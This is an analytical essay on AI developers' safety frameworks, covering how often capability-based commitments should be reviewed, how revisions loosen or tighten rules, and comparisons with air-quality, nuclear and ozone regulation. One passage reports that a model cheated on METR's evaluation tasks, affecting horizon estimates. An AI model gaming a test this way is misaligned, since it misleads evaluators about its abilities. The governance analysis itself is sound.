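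Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he points to records of real work at OpenAI and Google, where tasks are much messier than benchmark problems. He argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

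OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along the usual S-shaped curve, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. On the same assumption, the 80% horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to about 16. This evidence is weak because there are only two data points for each of the two months, and the tasks that staff give to agents may have become harder over the period. Still, Naam seems to be right about the level and about the 80% horizon, while the 50% trend is not far from METR's.

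How often a commitment should be reviewed depends partly on the kind of work it concerns. OpenAI found that agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run its models. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models learn fastest where a computer can check success automatically, as it can with a break-in, so there is a case for reviewing commitments on hacking more often than commitments that depend on models having good research judgement.

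The doubling time could also shrink. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns a normal year's 9-fold increase in effective scale into an 81-fold increase. In the table above, it moves a developer from the four-month row to the two-month row, and growth under annual review rises from 11-fold to 128-fold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is already close to double its earlier pace, at 1.9 times as fast, although the four-month figure probably includes some of that acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Scheduled reviews would be of little use in that case. It is an extrapolation, though, and lower estimates of the acceleration imply much slower growth.

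### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

METR's November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One difficulty is getting a human baseline, because it is harder to pay many experts to spend weeks on a task than to pay experts to spend an afternoon on it. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated that the longest new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set.

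Cheating is a second difficulty. METR made one estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that counted cheating as failure, one that counted it as success, and a third that left out the attempts in which the model cheated. The third estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years. At four months per doubling, that interval covers more than three years of progress.

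Even the standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours. That range spans three doublings, or a year of progress. Reviews should happen every few months, so a developer cannot use a measurement this uncertain to decide whether one is due.

### Where to set an early warning

A developer that begins building safeguards when a model reaches the dangerous level has begun too late. It needs a warning level below the dangerous one, and the right gap follows from the same arithmetic. If tests come every *M* months and safeguards take *B* months to build, a model could cross the warning level just after one test and improve for *M* + *B* months before the safeguards are ready. The warning level must therefore be no higher than

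$$\text{warning level} = \text{dangerous level} \times 2^{-(M+B)/d}$$

With monthly tests and three months to build, the total is four months, which is one doubling when *d* is four, so the warning level must be half the dangerous level. If the doubling time fell to two months, the warning level would have to be a quarter of the dangerous level.

Suppose a developer decided that a model with a 40-hour horizon would be dangerous (an invented figure). The warning level should then be 20 hours. METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 5 to 40 hours, so the model could be anywhere from a quarter of the warning level to the dangerous level. To guard against an error that large, the developer would have to act when its best estimate was about 6 hours, because the true value could be three and a half times that, or about 20 hours.

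Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold margin, measured by the scale of training. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin. It said it had used rough predictions because its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It judged the risk minimal at the time but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

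A very low warning level also has a drawback, since the developer will build safeguards for many models that turn out not to need them. Anthropic accepted that drawback when it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. This seems clearly right when the safeguard mostly inconveniences a few legitimate biologists, but the decision is harder when the safeguard is a pause in training.

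### What the three companies promise

Anthropic's interval of three to six months between reports allows 2.4-fold to 4-fold growth with the central assumptions. Its first two reports came out in February and August 2026, so the actual gap has been near the upper end. But Anthropic sets no date for reviewing the policy itself, which its responsible officer proposes to change "as needed". An outside party separately checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures.

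California law requires large frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to review their frameworks at least once a year. Under the central assumptions, if a company reviewed its framework only once a year, capability would grow 11-fold before new rules applied.

Google DeepMind has revised its framework faster than that, publishing versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The gap between versions shrank from almost nine months to a little under seven. If it keeps revising every seven months and takes two more to adopt the changes, growth over those nine months is a little under 5-fold.

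OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on managing changes, with separate parts on approving updates and assessing the framework. The company's capability thresholds are in a different document, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. METR was still judging GPT-5.6 Sol against that version in June 2026, 14 months later, which is enough time for the 11-fold growth in the example. OpenAI may well have reviewed the text in between and decided not to change it, but outsiders can only tell that a review took place if the company publishes the result.

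Using both a fixed schedule and a capability test to trigger reviews is safer than using either alone. Suppose a developer reviews its commitments every six months, and also whenever its tests show that capability has doubled since the last review. If the tests work, the review comes after four months and capability grows about 2.8-fold before new rules apply. If the tests miss the doubling, the six-month review limits growth to 4-fold. If the scheduled reviews were annual instead, the same failure would allow 11-fold growth. The less a developer can trust its tests, the shorter the fixed interval has to be, and developers currently have good reason not to trust their tests very much. Six months looks like the longest interval that is easy to defend.

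### What frequent review costs

Quarterly review would be even better if reviewers could do it without rushing. Anthropic once required testing every three months, but extended the interval to six because rushed testing gave worse results. A bad review can be worse than a late one if it approves old rules that a careful review would have changed.

These reports also take readers' time. The August report was 186 pages long, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he now has that much more to read every so often, nearly all of it new. He was sceptical of these reports at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

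Outside reviewers are scarce, which may limit how often commitments can be reviewed. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. One such investigation every quarter at each of the twelve developers with a published framework would occupy about 29 people full-time. But METR examined only one question. If a full review needed four investigations of that size, quarterly reviews would require well over 100 people, in a field of a few hundred. Reviewing every six months would halve that number.

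Frequent revision also makes rules harder to follow and to audit. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, on average about one every five weeks. Although several of the changes were small, an auditor checking the company's conduct from January through July would have to apply six versions, including the one in force at the start of the year.

Reviews can also be too frequent to show whether the previous changes worked. If reviews are quarterly and changes take two months to adopt, each new rule has been in effect for only one month when the next review begins. A developer that wanted to keep growth below twofold would have to review every two months, so each review would start on the day the previous changes took effect.

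Much of this burden comes from treating every review as a chance to rewrite the policy. A developer could run automated tests every month, publish a full assessment every three to six months, and change the wording only when an assessment gives a reason to. Staff and auditors would then have a fairly stable text to work from, and the developer would still find out within months if part of it became outdated.

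## Who may change a commitment, and how weakening is told from updating

When a review finds that a large developer's commitment is out of date, the person who rewrites it works for the company or sits on its board. Revising a commitment involves proposing new wording, gathering evidence for it, obtaining approval, giving notice, publishing the change and deciding which models it covers. The companies have published a fair amount about approval and much less about the other steps.

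### Who approves a revision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The Trust can therefore object to a revision but can block it only through the directors it elects.

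The Trust has firmer powers over risk reports. Since April 2026 it has been able to order an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs its approval to select the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that its rivals create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But the board only has to consult the Trust before deleting that requirement from the policy.

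Anthropic must publish a new version of its safety commitments on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule without advance notice. It must also log the differences. The clause on changes doesn't require evidence for a change, and doesn't address what happens to a model already in training. In practice, Anthropic explains most changes and publishes marked-up copies of many versions.

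Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse that decision. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 assigned internal councils to approve the company's response when a model nears a threshold, but did not create an independent body like Anthropic's Trust. Google has also had less occasion for a disputed revision on automated AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that, according to the model's documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of Google's thresholds in that area.

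### Stricter, looser, clearer or moved

One way to classify a revision is to compare what the old and new versions permit. The new version is looser if it permits everything the old one did and more, and stricter if it permits only some of what the old one did. It is clearer if the two differ only in cases where readers disagreed about the old wording. Many revisions are mixed, permitting some things the old version ruled out and ruling out others it permitted. A company can also move a duty to another document, where it may be easier or harder to enforce.

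A looser rule isn't necessarily worse, since the old rule may have been pointless. The table therefore gives the company's reason for each change beside the main objection to it.

| Version | Change | Class | Company's reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far from a threshold | Looser | The best tests change too often to fix | A missing test is no longer a clear breach |
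| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below | Looser | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | The main version history did not mention it |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more company insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier through jailbreaks | The change came days before the rule first applied |
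| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the pledge to pause with conditional promises | Looser | A lone pause could hand the lead to careless rivals | People had relied on the pledge |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Added risk reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps | Stricter | More transparency and accountability | Anthropic largely reports on itself |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Trust powers over outside review | Stricter | Formal oversight | The Trust still cannot block a revision |
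| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed | Closer match to the feared threat | Outsiders can't easily tell which models it lets through |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Guaranteed the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company | Fewer people can spot a misleading public version |
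| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Removed persuasion from the framework | Moved | It doesn't meet the definition of severe harm | Terms of service bind users more than OpenAI |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Allowed safeguards to change if a rival releases a risky model | Looser | The wider risk may have changed | One careless developer can lower the standard for others |

The rewritten weapons threshold is narrower in the capability it requires but broader in the damage it covers. In February, it covered a model that could significantly help a team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered a model that can replace one of the world's few leading specialists in designing a weapon whose damage would be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. A model that greatly helps experts without replacing the specialist could therefore meet only the old threshold, while one that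 replaces the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would meet only the new one.

A rule change can be hard to notice. When Anthropic dropped the promise to define ASL-4 in advance, the summary on its website listed the additions in version 2.1 but not the deletion. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that a reader had to open a marked-up copy, linked from the same page, to see it.

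### What replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the pledge to pause and included an escape clause. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge before Anthropic had invoked that clause. The company's fear of careless rivals does not fully explain the change, because the old text already provided for them. A better argument is that Anthropic no longer expected to keep the old promise and wanted to say so. GovAI broadly accepts this, since it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

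Mowshowitz is much more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, he reads the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He still gives some weight to the regular risk reports and to the need for senior approval.

The roadmaps fit his description. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls their goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". But the company keeps a good record of changes to them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October and removed it on 19 October. Anthropic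 itself judged that it had met the goal, but the updates preserve the original wording, so readers can see exactly what it had promised.

Anthropic also promises to try not to lower a roadmap goal merely because it can't meet that goal. This is close to a rule against weakening commitments for convenience, but it applies to the roadmap, not to the capability thresholds or the promises about pausing.

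Two promises in version 3.0 could raise Anthropic's standards. If all the competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained, Anthropic will match their overall protection and delay its own models until it does. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. The first promise is much stronger, but it will rarely apply, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor and lapses if even one is careless.

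### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's first framework, OpenAI (2023), was also a "living document". Under it, the company would release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it began rating a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, and allowed the release of a "high" model if the safeguards were good enough. A model with dangerous abilities and effective safeguards might have passed under either version, so the change may be a smaller loosening than it appears.

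The clause on rivals is a more substantial change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's own *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more qualified. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

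These conditions would prevent a race to the very bottom if OpenAI applied them strictly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They also don't prevent a slower decline. If a rival weakens its safeguards and OpenAI moves halfway towards it, the rival can cite OpenAI's change to justify weakening them again. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one and praised its attention to misbehaving models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

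In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The subject has since partly returned under a heading on harmful manipulation in the separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. Moving a duty need not weaken it, and here the newer document may have restored some of what the revision removed.

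Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal requirements. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, that this document is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that the company cares about safety, but they don't address Calvin's complaint about what the document requires.

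In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. It had just determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had a good reason to write something new, though the timing looks suspicious, because the April 2025 version required it to halt development of a critical model until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. Specifying those safeguards would update the framework as the old text required, while raising the threshold or dropping the halt would weaken it.

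### How much the timing of a change reveals

Anthropic changed several of its rules shortly before the old versions would have mattered. It dropped its promise to define ASL-4 about seven weeks before releasing its first ASL-3 model, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before that release. It rewrote its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date its August risk report covered.

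Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies make 30% of the revisions that loosen a commitment for convenience and the rest honestly, and that 80% of the convenient revisions come in the last two months before a rule would apply. If only 10% of the honest revisions come that late, a late revision has a 77% chance of having been made for convenience. But people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first try to apply it. If half of the honest revisions come late for that reason, the chance falls to 41%. Late timing is a good reason to examine a change closely, but it is not enough to show that the change was made for convenience.

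### A threshold rewritten as models approached it

The July change is the best example, because the public can compare the old and new wording and knows roughly how close Anthropic's models were to the threshold. In February, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. The July version replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace without significant help from AI, including the fastest that Anthropic has sustained.

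Suppose that models gained 10 points a year on some index from 2018 to 2024, then 14 a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and that they now gain 24. This exceeds the threshold of 20 points a year under the February baseline but falls short of the threshold under the July wording, which is at least 28. The comparison is inexact because the February version concerned what a single model could do. But Anthropic's real baseline may also have risen. Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, and any such progress that lasted three model generations would count towards the new baseline.

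Anthropic gave a different reason for the July change. It considered a case in which AI tools double the pace of research while other factors, such as a shortage of easy ideas, halve it. Progress would continue at 10 points a year, although without AI it would have fallen to 5. Anthropic decided that this should not count as meeting the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling each other. It wants the threshold to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

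That is a sensible reason for an alarm about self-improvement. But the threshold also warns that safeguards may soon be too weak, and for that purpose it hardly matters why models are improving so fast. A company whose models gain 24 points a year has less time to prepare than one whose models gain 10, whether the extra speed comes from AI, hiring or more computing power.

The July change is therefore clearer than the February text and probably looser in effect. Anthropic published its reasons and declared the threshold met four months later, just before selling shares to the public, so the change doesn't look like an attempt to avoid the threshold permanently. But it may have delayed the declaration. If Anthropic had found in July that a model met the threshold, its policy would have required a full outside review of the heavily redacted August report. METR was already reviewing the relevant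 chapter, so any delay probably had little practical effect.

The November declaration may also have made Anthropic's conditional promise to pause relevant. But the promise requires clear evidence that the company has a lead, which would be hard to find with rivals only a few months behind.

### The argument for flexibility

Early safety rules rested on guesses, some of them poor. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers. By October 2024 it thought the abilities it had first specified did not justify ASL-3 protection, so it used them as a trigger for further testing instead. Keeping the old rule would have diverted scarce staff time to the wrong problem.

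The same revision removed a rule that testers should use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. Research had advanced, and Anthropic now asks testers to match the effort it expects from an attacker. This is harder to verify, but the 1% rule didn't limit how much compute an attacker could use.

The argument that a lone pause only hands the lead to others is harder to assess. It assumes that rivals would carry on, that they would be less careful, and that the company that paused would lose much of its influence. These assumptions are plausible for a pause of a year or more but doubtful for a short one. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by at least six weeks on its own, which suggests that it can exercise some caution without being certain what its rivals will do. Competitors also sometimes respond to each other's example. Altman promised outside evaluators on the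 same day as Amodei, although the agreements that followed fell short of his pledge.

### The argument for binding rules

Companies tend to weaken their commitments when keeping them becomes hard, so a policy they can rewrite at that point is least protective just when people need it. Mowshowitz expects developers to alter a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but in his post on the August report he argues that they should honour it anyway. If a company makes exceptions whenever it thinks it is safe to do so, outsiders learn nothing about what it would do when it wrongly thinks so.

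Binding rules also get work done. Anthropic says its earlier policy was a "forcing function" because the prospect of missing a requirement made several teams finish safety work that competed with commercial priorities. It hopes the roadmaps will do the same. But a team that knows its deadline can move will give it less priority, so Anthropic's account of what worked supports keeping some deadlines firm.

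Companies should probably be flexible about their methods and much less flexible about the consequences they have committed to. New research can quickly make a test obsolete, but it rarely does the same to a promise to delay a model that lacks adequate protections. That promise can still become a mistake if competitors behave badly enough, so it needs an exception that the company can't invoke whenever it likes.

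### Rules for changing the rules

The easiest way to help readers tell weakening from updating is to publish a marked-up text with reasons for the changes. Anthropic already does most of this. It would help more if the company also had to classify each change and list every loosening at the top of the summary, where deleted promises would be hard to miss. A company could misclassify a change, but critics could then point to a specific false statement.

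If a developer had to give 30 days' notice before loosening a rule, employees, customers and evaluators could object before the change took effect. Tightening a rule should need no notice, because a delay could leave a known danger unaddressed. The developer should treat a change as loosening if it loosens the rule in some ways and tightens it in others, or if its effect is disputed. Otherwise, the developer could call any awkward change a clarification. If Anthropic had followed such a rule in 2026, it would have had to publish its July threshold by 8 June.

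A determined company can give notice and weaken a commitment anyway, so a stronger rule would forbid loosening a requirement that is about to apply. "About to apply" is hard to define, but a developer could freeze a threshold once its own best estimate came within 25% of it, or once it expected to cross it within six months. If METR's figure of 1.97 is right, such a freeze would probably have applied when Anthropic changed the wording in July.

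Freezing a badly drafted threshold would preserve its faults, a serious drawback when readers disagree about what it means. The company could instead publish the better wording at once, apply both versions until its next risk report, and act if a model met either. In the invented example, 24 points a year would have triggered a review under the February baseline. Anthropic could then have explained why it thought the trigger was premature. This would have caused it some embarrassment and taken a few weeks of reviewers' time.

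An escape clause with a stated price lets a company drop a rule, but makes doing so expensive enough to discourage trivial excuses. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $10 million by skipping eight weeks of tests, and rewriting the rule cost it only $3 million. If it first had to pay $15 million towards independent safety research, it would lose money by abandoning the tests for convenience. If the rule had become useless and was costing the company $40 million, it would pay the $15 million and drop the rule.

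This works only when a company gains more from leaving a commitment for honest reasons than for dishonest ones. In a close race, skipping a pause might be worth billions, and no plausible payment would deter the company. It would then have to provide something it cannot easily buy, such as a public statement that its model poses a high risk, signed by the directors who approved the release. Anthropic's policy has a mild version of this requirement. When Anthropic relies on its rivals' conduct to justify a high level of risk, it must describe the competition, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to warn the public and obtain regulation.

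An expiry date is safer on an exception to a safety rule than on the rule itself. A rule that lapses unless the board renews it will disappear when directors are busy or divided. With a dated exception, a developer could, for example, suspend a requirement for 90 days, after which it would apply again unless the board approved another suspension and published its reasons.

Outsiders should also review proposed changes before the board votes on them. The outside checks that Anthropic's policy requires don't cover drafts of the policy itself. The reviewer would need the company's private estimates, because the significance of a change to a threshold depends on whether the current acceleration is 1.2 or 1.97. In July 2026 the public had no way to tell which it was. It would be enough for the reviewer to publish, before the vote, whether the change loosens the rule and how soon the old rule would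 have applied. The reviewer wouldn't need a veto, which no company is likely to offer.

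## How other fields keep safety rules current

Government regulators struggled to keep rules up to date long before AI developers did. *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* (Wansley, 2016) attributes the problem to structural incentives not to act, pressure from regulated firms and competing priorities.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that practise "planned adaptation", which means committing in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and making a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review. They collected 32 candidates from an earlier survey and from lawyers and officials, but only five qualified. In over half of the cases, they could not confirm that anyone had carried out the programme or that it had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or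 five years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or did the reverse. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

Five out of 32 probably overstates how common planned adaptation is among regulators, because most of the programmes on the list had been suggested as examples of revision. The five cover outdoor air, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues found that the pressure to adopt planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work apart from those who decide whether to change the rule.

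Agencies have some good reasons to be reluctant to revise their rules. A rule that may soon be softened is hard to enforce, and officials who reverse themselves can look weak. But setting a review date gives people a reason to pay for research into whether a decision was right. They have little reason to do so if everyone treats the decision as permanent.

The air-quality programme and three review systems from outside the survey show how much the details matter.

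| System | Interval | Who gathers evidence | Who decides | May rules be loosened? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air-quality standards | Five years, or sooner | Agency scientists, checked by an outside committee | Head of the agency | Yes | Reviews often years late; fine-particle limit cut from 15 to 12 to 9 |
| Nuclear safety reviews | Ten years | Plant operator | National regulator | Reviews look for improvements | Many upgrades; accidents too rare to measure the effect |
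| Montreal Protocol | Four years at most | International expert panels | Member governments, by vote if necessary | Yes, and slightly in practice | A planned 50% cut became a full phase-out within about three years, and members later brought the deadline forward |
| Paris Agreement | Five years | Governments and a joint stocktake | Each government for itself | The treaty expects progress but sets no penalty | Many pledges late; global emissions still rising in 2024 |

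### Air quality and the five-year deadline

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. The U.S. Code required it to complete a "thorough review" of these limits and the science behind them by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The agency may also act sooner. EPA researchers summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of seven outsiders, checks the summary. Policy staff then recommend whether to change the limit, and the head of the agency decides. Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that courts do not let the EPA consider costs when it sets or revises these limits.

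The EPA reviewed and updated only one of the six standards by the first deadline, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1994 a federal court ordered the EPA to finish reviewing its particle standards by 31 January 1997, because almost 12 years had passed since its last review of the science. The EPA had asked for a deadline almost two years later. The court thought the agency had in effect nullified the review scheme, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1994).

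Lawsuits continued to drive the timing of revisions. The 2006 limit on fine particles came four years late, according to *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards*, and in 2012 several states and the American Lung Association sued over the next deadline. Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015) describes the resulting revision, published in January 2013, as partly a response to a court order. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines of all kinds and found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

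A right to sue helps only if someone wants the review. By April 2026, reviews of five of the six pollutants were overdue, and the EPA had last reviewed the carbon monoxide standard in 2011, yet nobody was suing to force these reviews. *NAAQS* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that environmental groups, which often bring such cases, feared what the current EPA would decide.

The EPA can also revise a limit between scheduled reviews. In 2020 it kept the fine-particle limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Under a new president it began reconsidering the limit in 2021, published a supplement covering newer studies in 2022, and cut the limit to 9 in 2024. After the presidency changed hands again, the EPA asked an appeals court to strike down its own rule, arguing that every revision needs a thorough review. The court refused on 26 June 2026, reasoning that requiring a full review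 each time would prevent the agency from responding promptly to new science.

In August, industry groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule*, 2026). The ruling may also make it easier for the current EPA to reopen existing limits, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026), so a faster procedure can loosen rules as well as tighten them.

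Scheduled reviews have changed which airborne particles the EPA regulates. The agency first limited all suspended particles, then only those under 10 micrometres across, and later added limits for those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. McCray and colleagues suggest that these changes might have come more slowly without scheduled reviews.

It is harder to show that the reviews improved health. The EPA projected that the 2024 limit would prevent 4,500 premature deaths (AP, 2026). By April 2026 the agency had not decided which areas failed to meet the new limit, and states do not have to prepare clean-up plans until it does. More than five years after the EPA tightened its ozone limit in 2015, an estimated 122 million people lived in areas that did not meet it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*.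 American air has become much cleaner over the decades, but cleaner vehicles and the decline of coal would have helped even if the EPA had never reviewed a limit.

### An independent committee that the agency can dismiss

According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the scientific committee worked quietly for nearly 30 years before it sharply criticised several EPA decisions. Its membership later became politically contested. By February 2020 the first Trump administration had replaced every member, leaving it without an epidemiologist, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The Biden administration then dismissed those members but reappointed two, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the whole committee again, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

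The seats on the EPA advisory committee stayed empty for more than a year. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists the replacements, who include employees of a steel company and a carbon black manufacturer and officials from Indiana and Texas. The agency promised rigorous, independent advice and said that state regulators deserved a stronger voice. Academic researchers usually make up most of the committee, but Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, found none among the appointees. The appointees do include an ophthalmologist. The law reserves a seat for a physician, and for 50 years it had gone to lung and heart specialists and others who had studied air pollution, according to Joselow (2026). Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*, reports that two nonprofits began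 bringing former members back together outside the government in July.

Separating the scientists from the decision-maker did not protect them, because the decision-maker appoints them and has been able to remove them. An AI developer has similar power if it can decline to invite an evaluator back. Fixed terms for evaluators would help only if the developer could not end them early and someone else chose the replacements.

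### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

Many countries require nuclear operators to review each plant thoroughly about every ten years, and a 2014 European Union directive makes this compulsory for member states. The operator compares the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built, and looks for practical improvements. The national regulator then judges the review and can order upgrades. In 2021, for example, France's regulator set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years, including better protection against the consequences of a core meltdown. Reviews of the individual reactors began in 2019 and will continue into the 2030s.

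The United States relies on continuous supervision of its nuclear plants. Its regulator can impose new requirements on existing plants at any time, but it generally has to show that the safety gain justifies the cost, unless the requirements are needed for adequate protection.

Japan had periodic safety reviews of its nuclear plants before the Fukushima accident of 2011, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident found that Japan's rules on these reviews, and on reassessing hazards, fell short of international practice. In 2008 the plant's operator calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the defences were designed for about 6 metres. Nothing obliged the operator to act on this calculation by a certain date. It commissioned further study and had not strengthened the defences when the tsunami came.

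Upgrades are good evidence that the reviews change nuclear plants, but weaker evidence that the reviews prevent meltdowns. Meltdowns are too rare to test this by comparing accident rates.

### How the ozone treaty tightened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members must reassess the limits at least every four years. Before each reassessment, expert panels report on the state of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes.

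Members can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty through a simplified procedure called an adjustment. A government circulates its proposal at least six months before a meeting. If members try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after official notice, without national ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it.

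The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had later deadlines. The procedure can also loosen rules. For example, a 2018 adjustment allowed a few small extra uses of replacement chemicals, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment.

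The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the four systems with strong evidence that revising the rules improved the outcome. Projections for the expert panels indicated that ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising under the 1987 limits alone. Under the tighter limits it has fallen, and in 2022 the scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. Atmospheric measurements also let outsiders check compliance. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

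### Paris pledges

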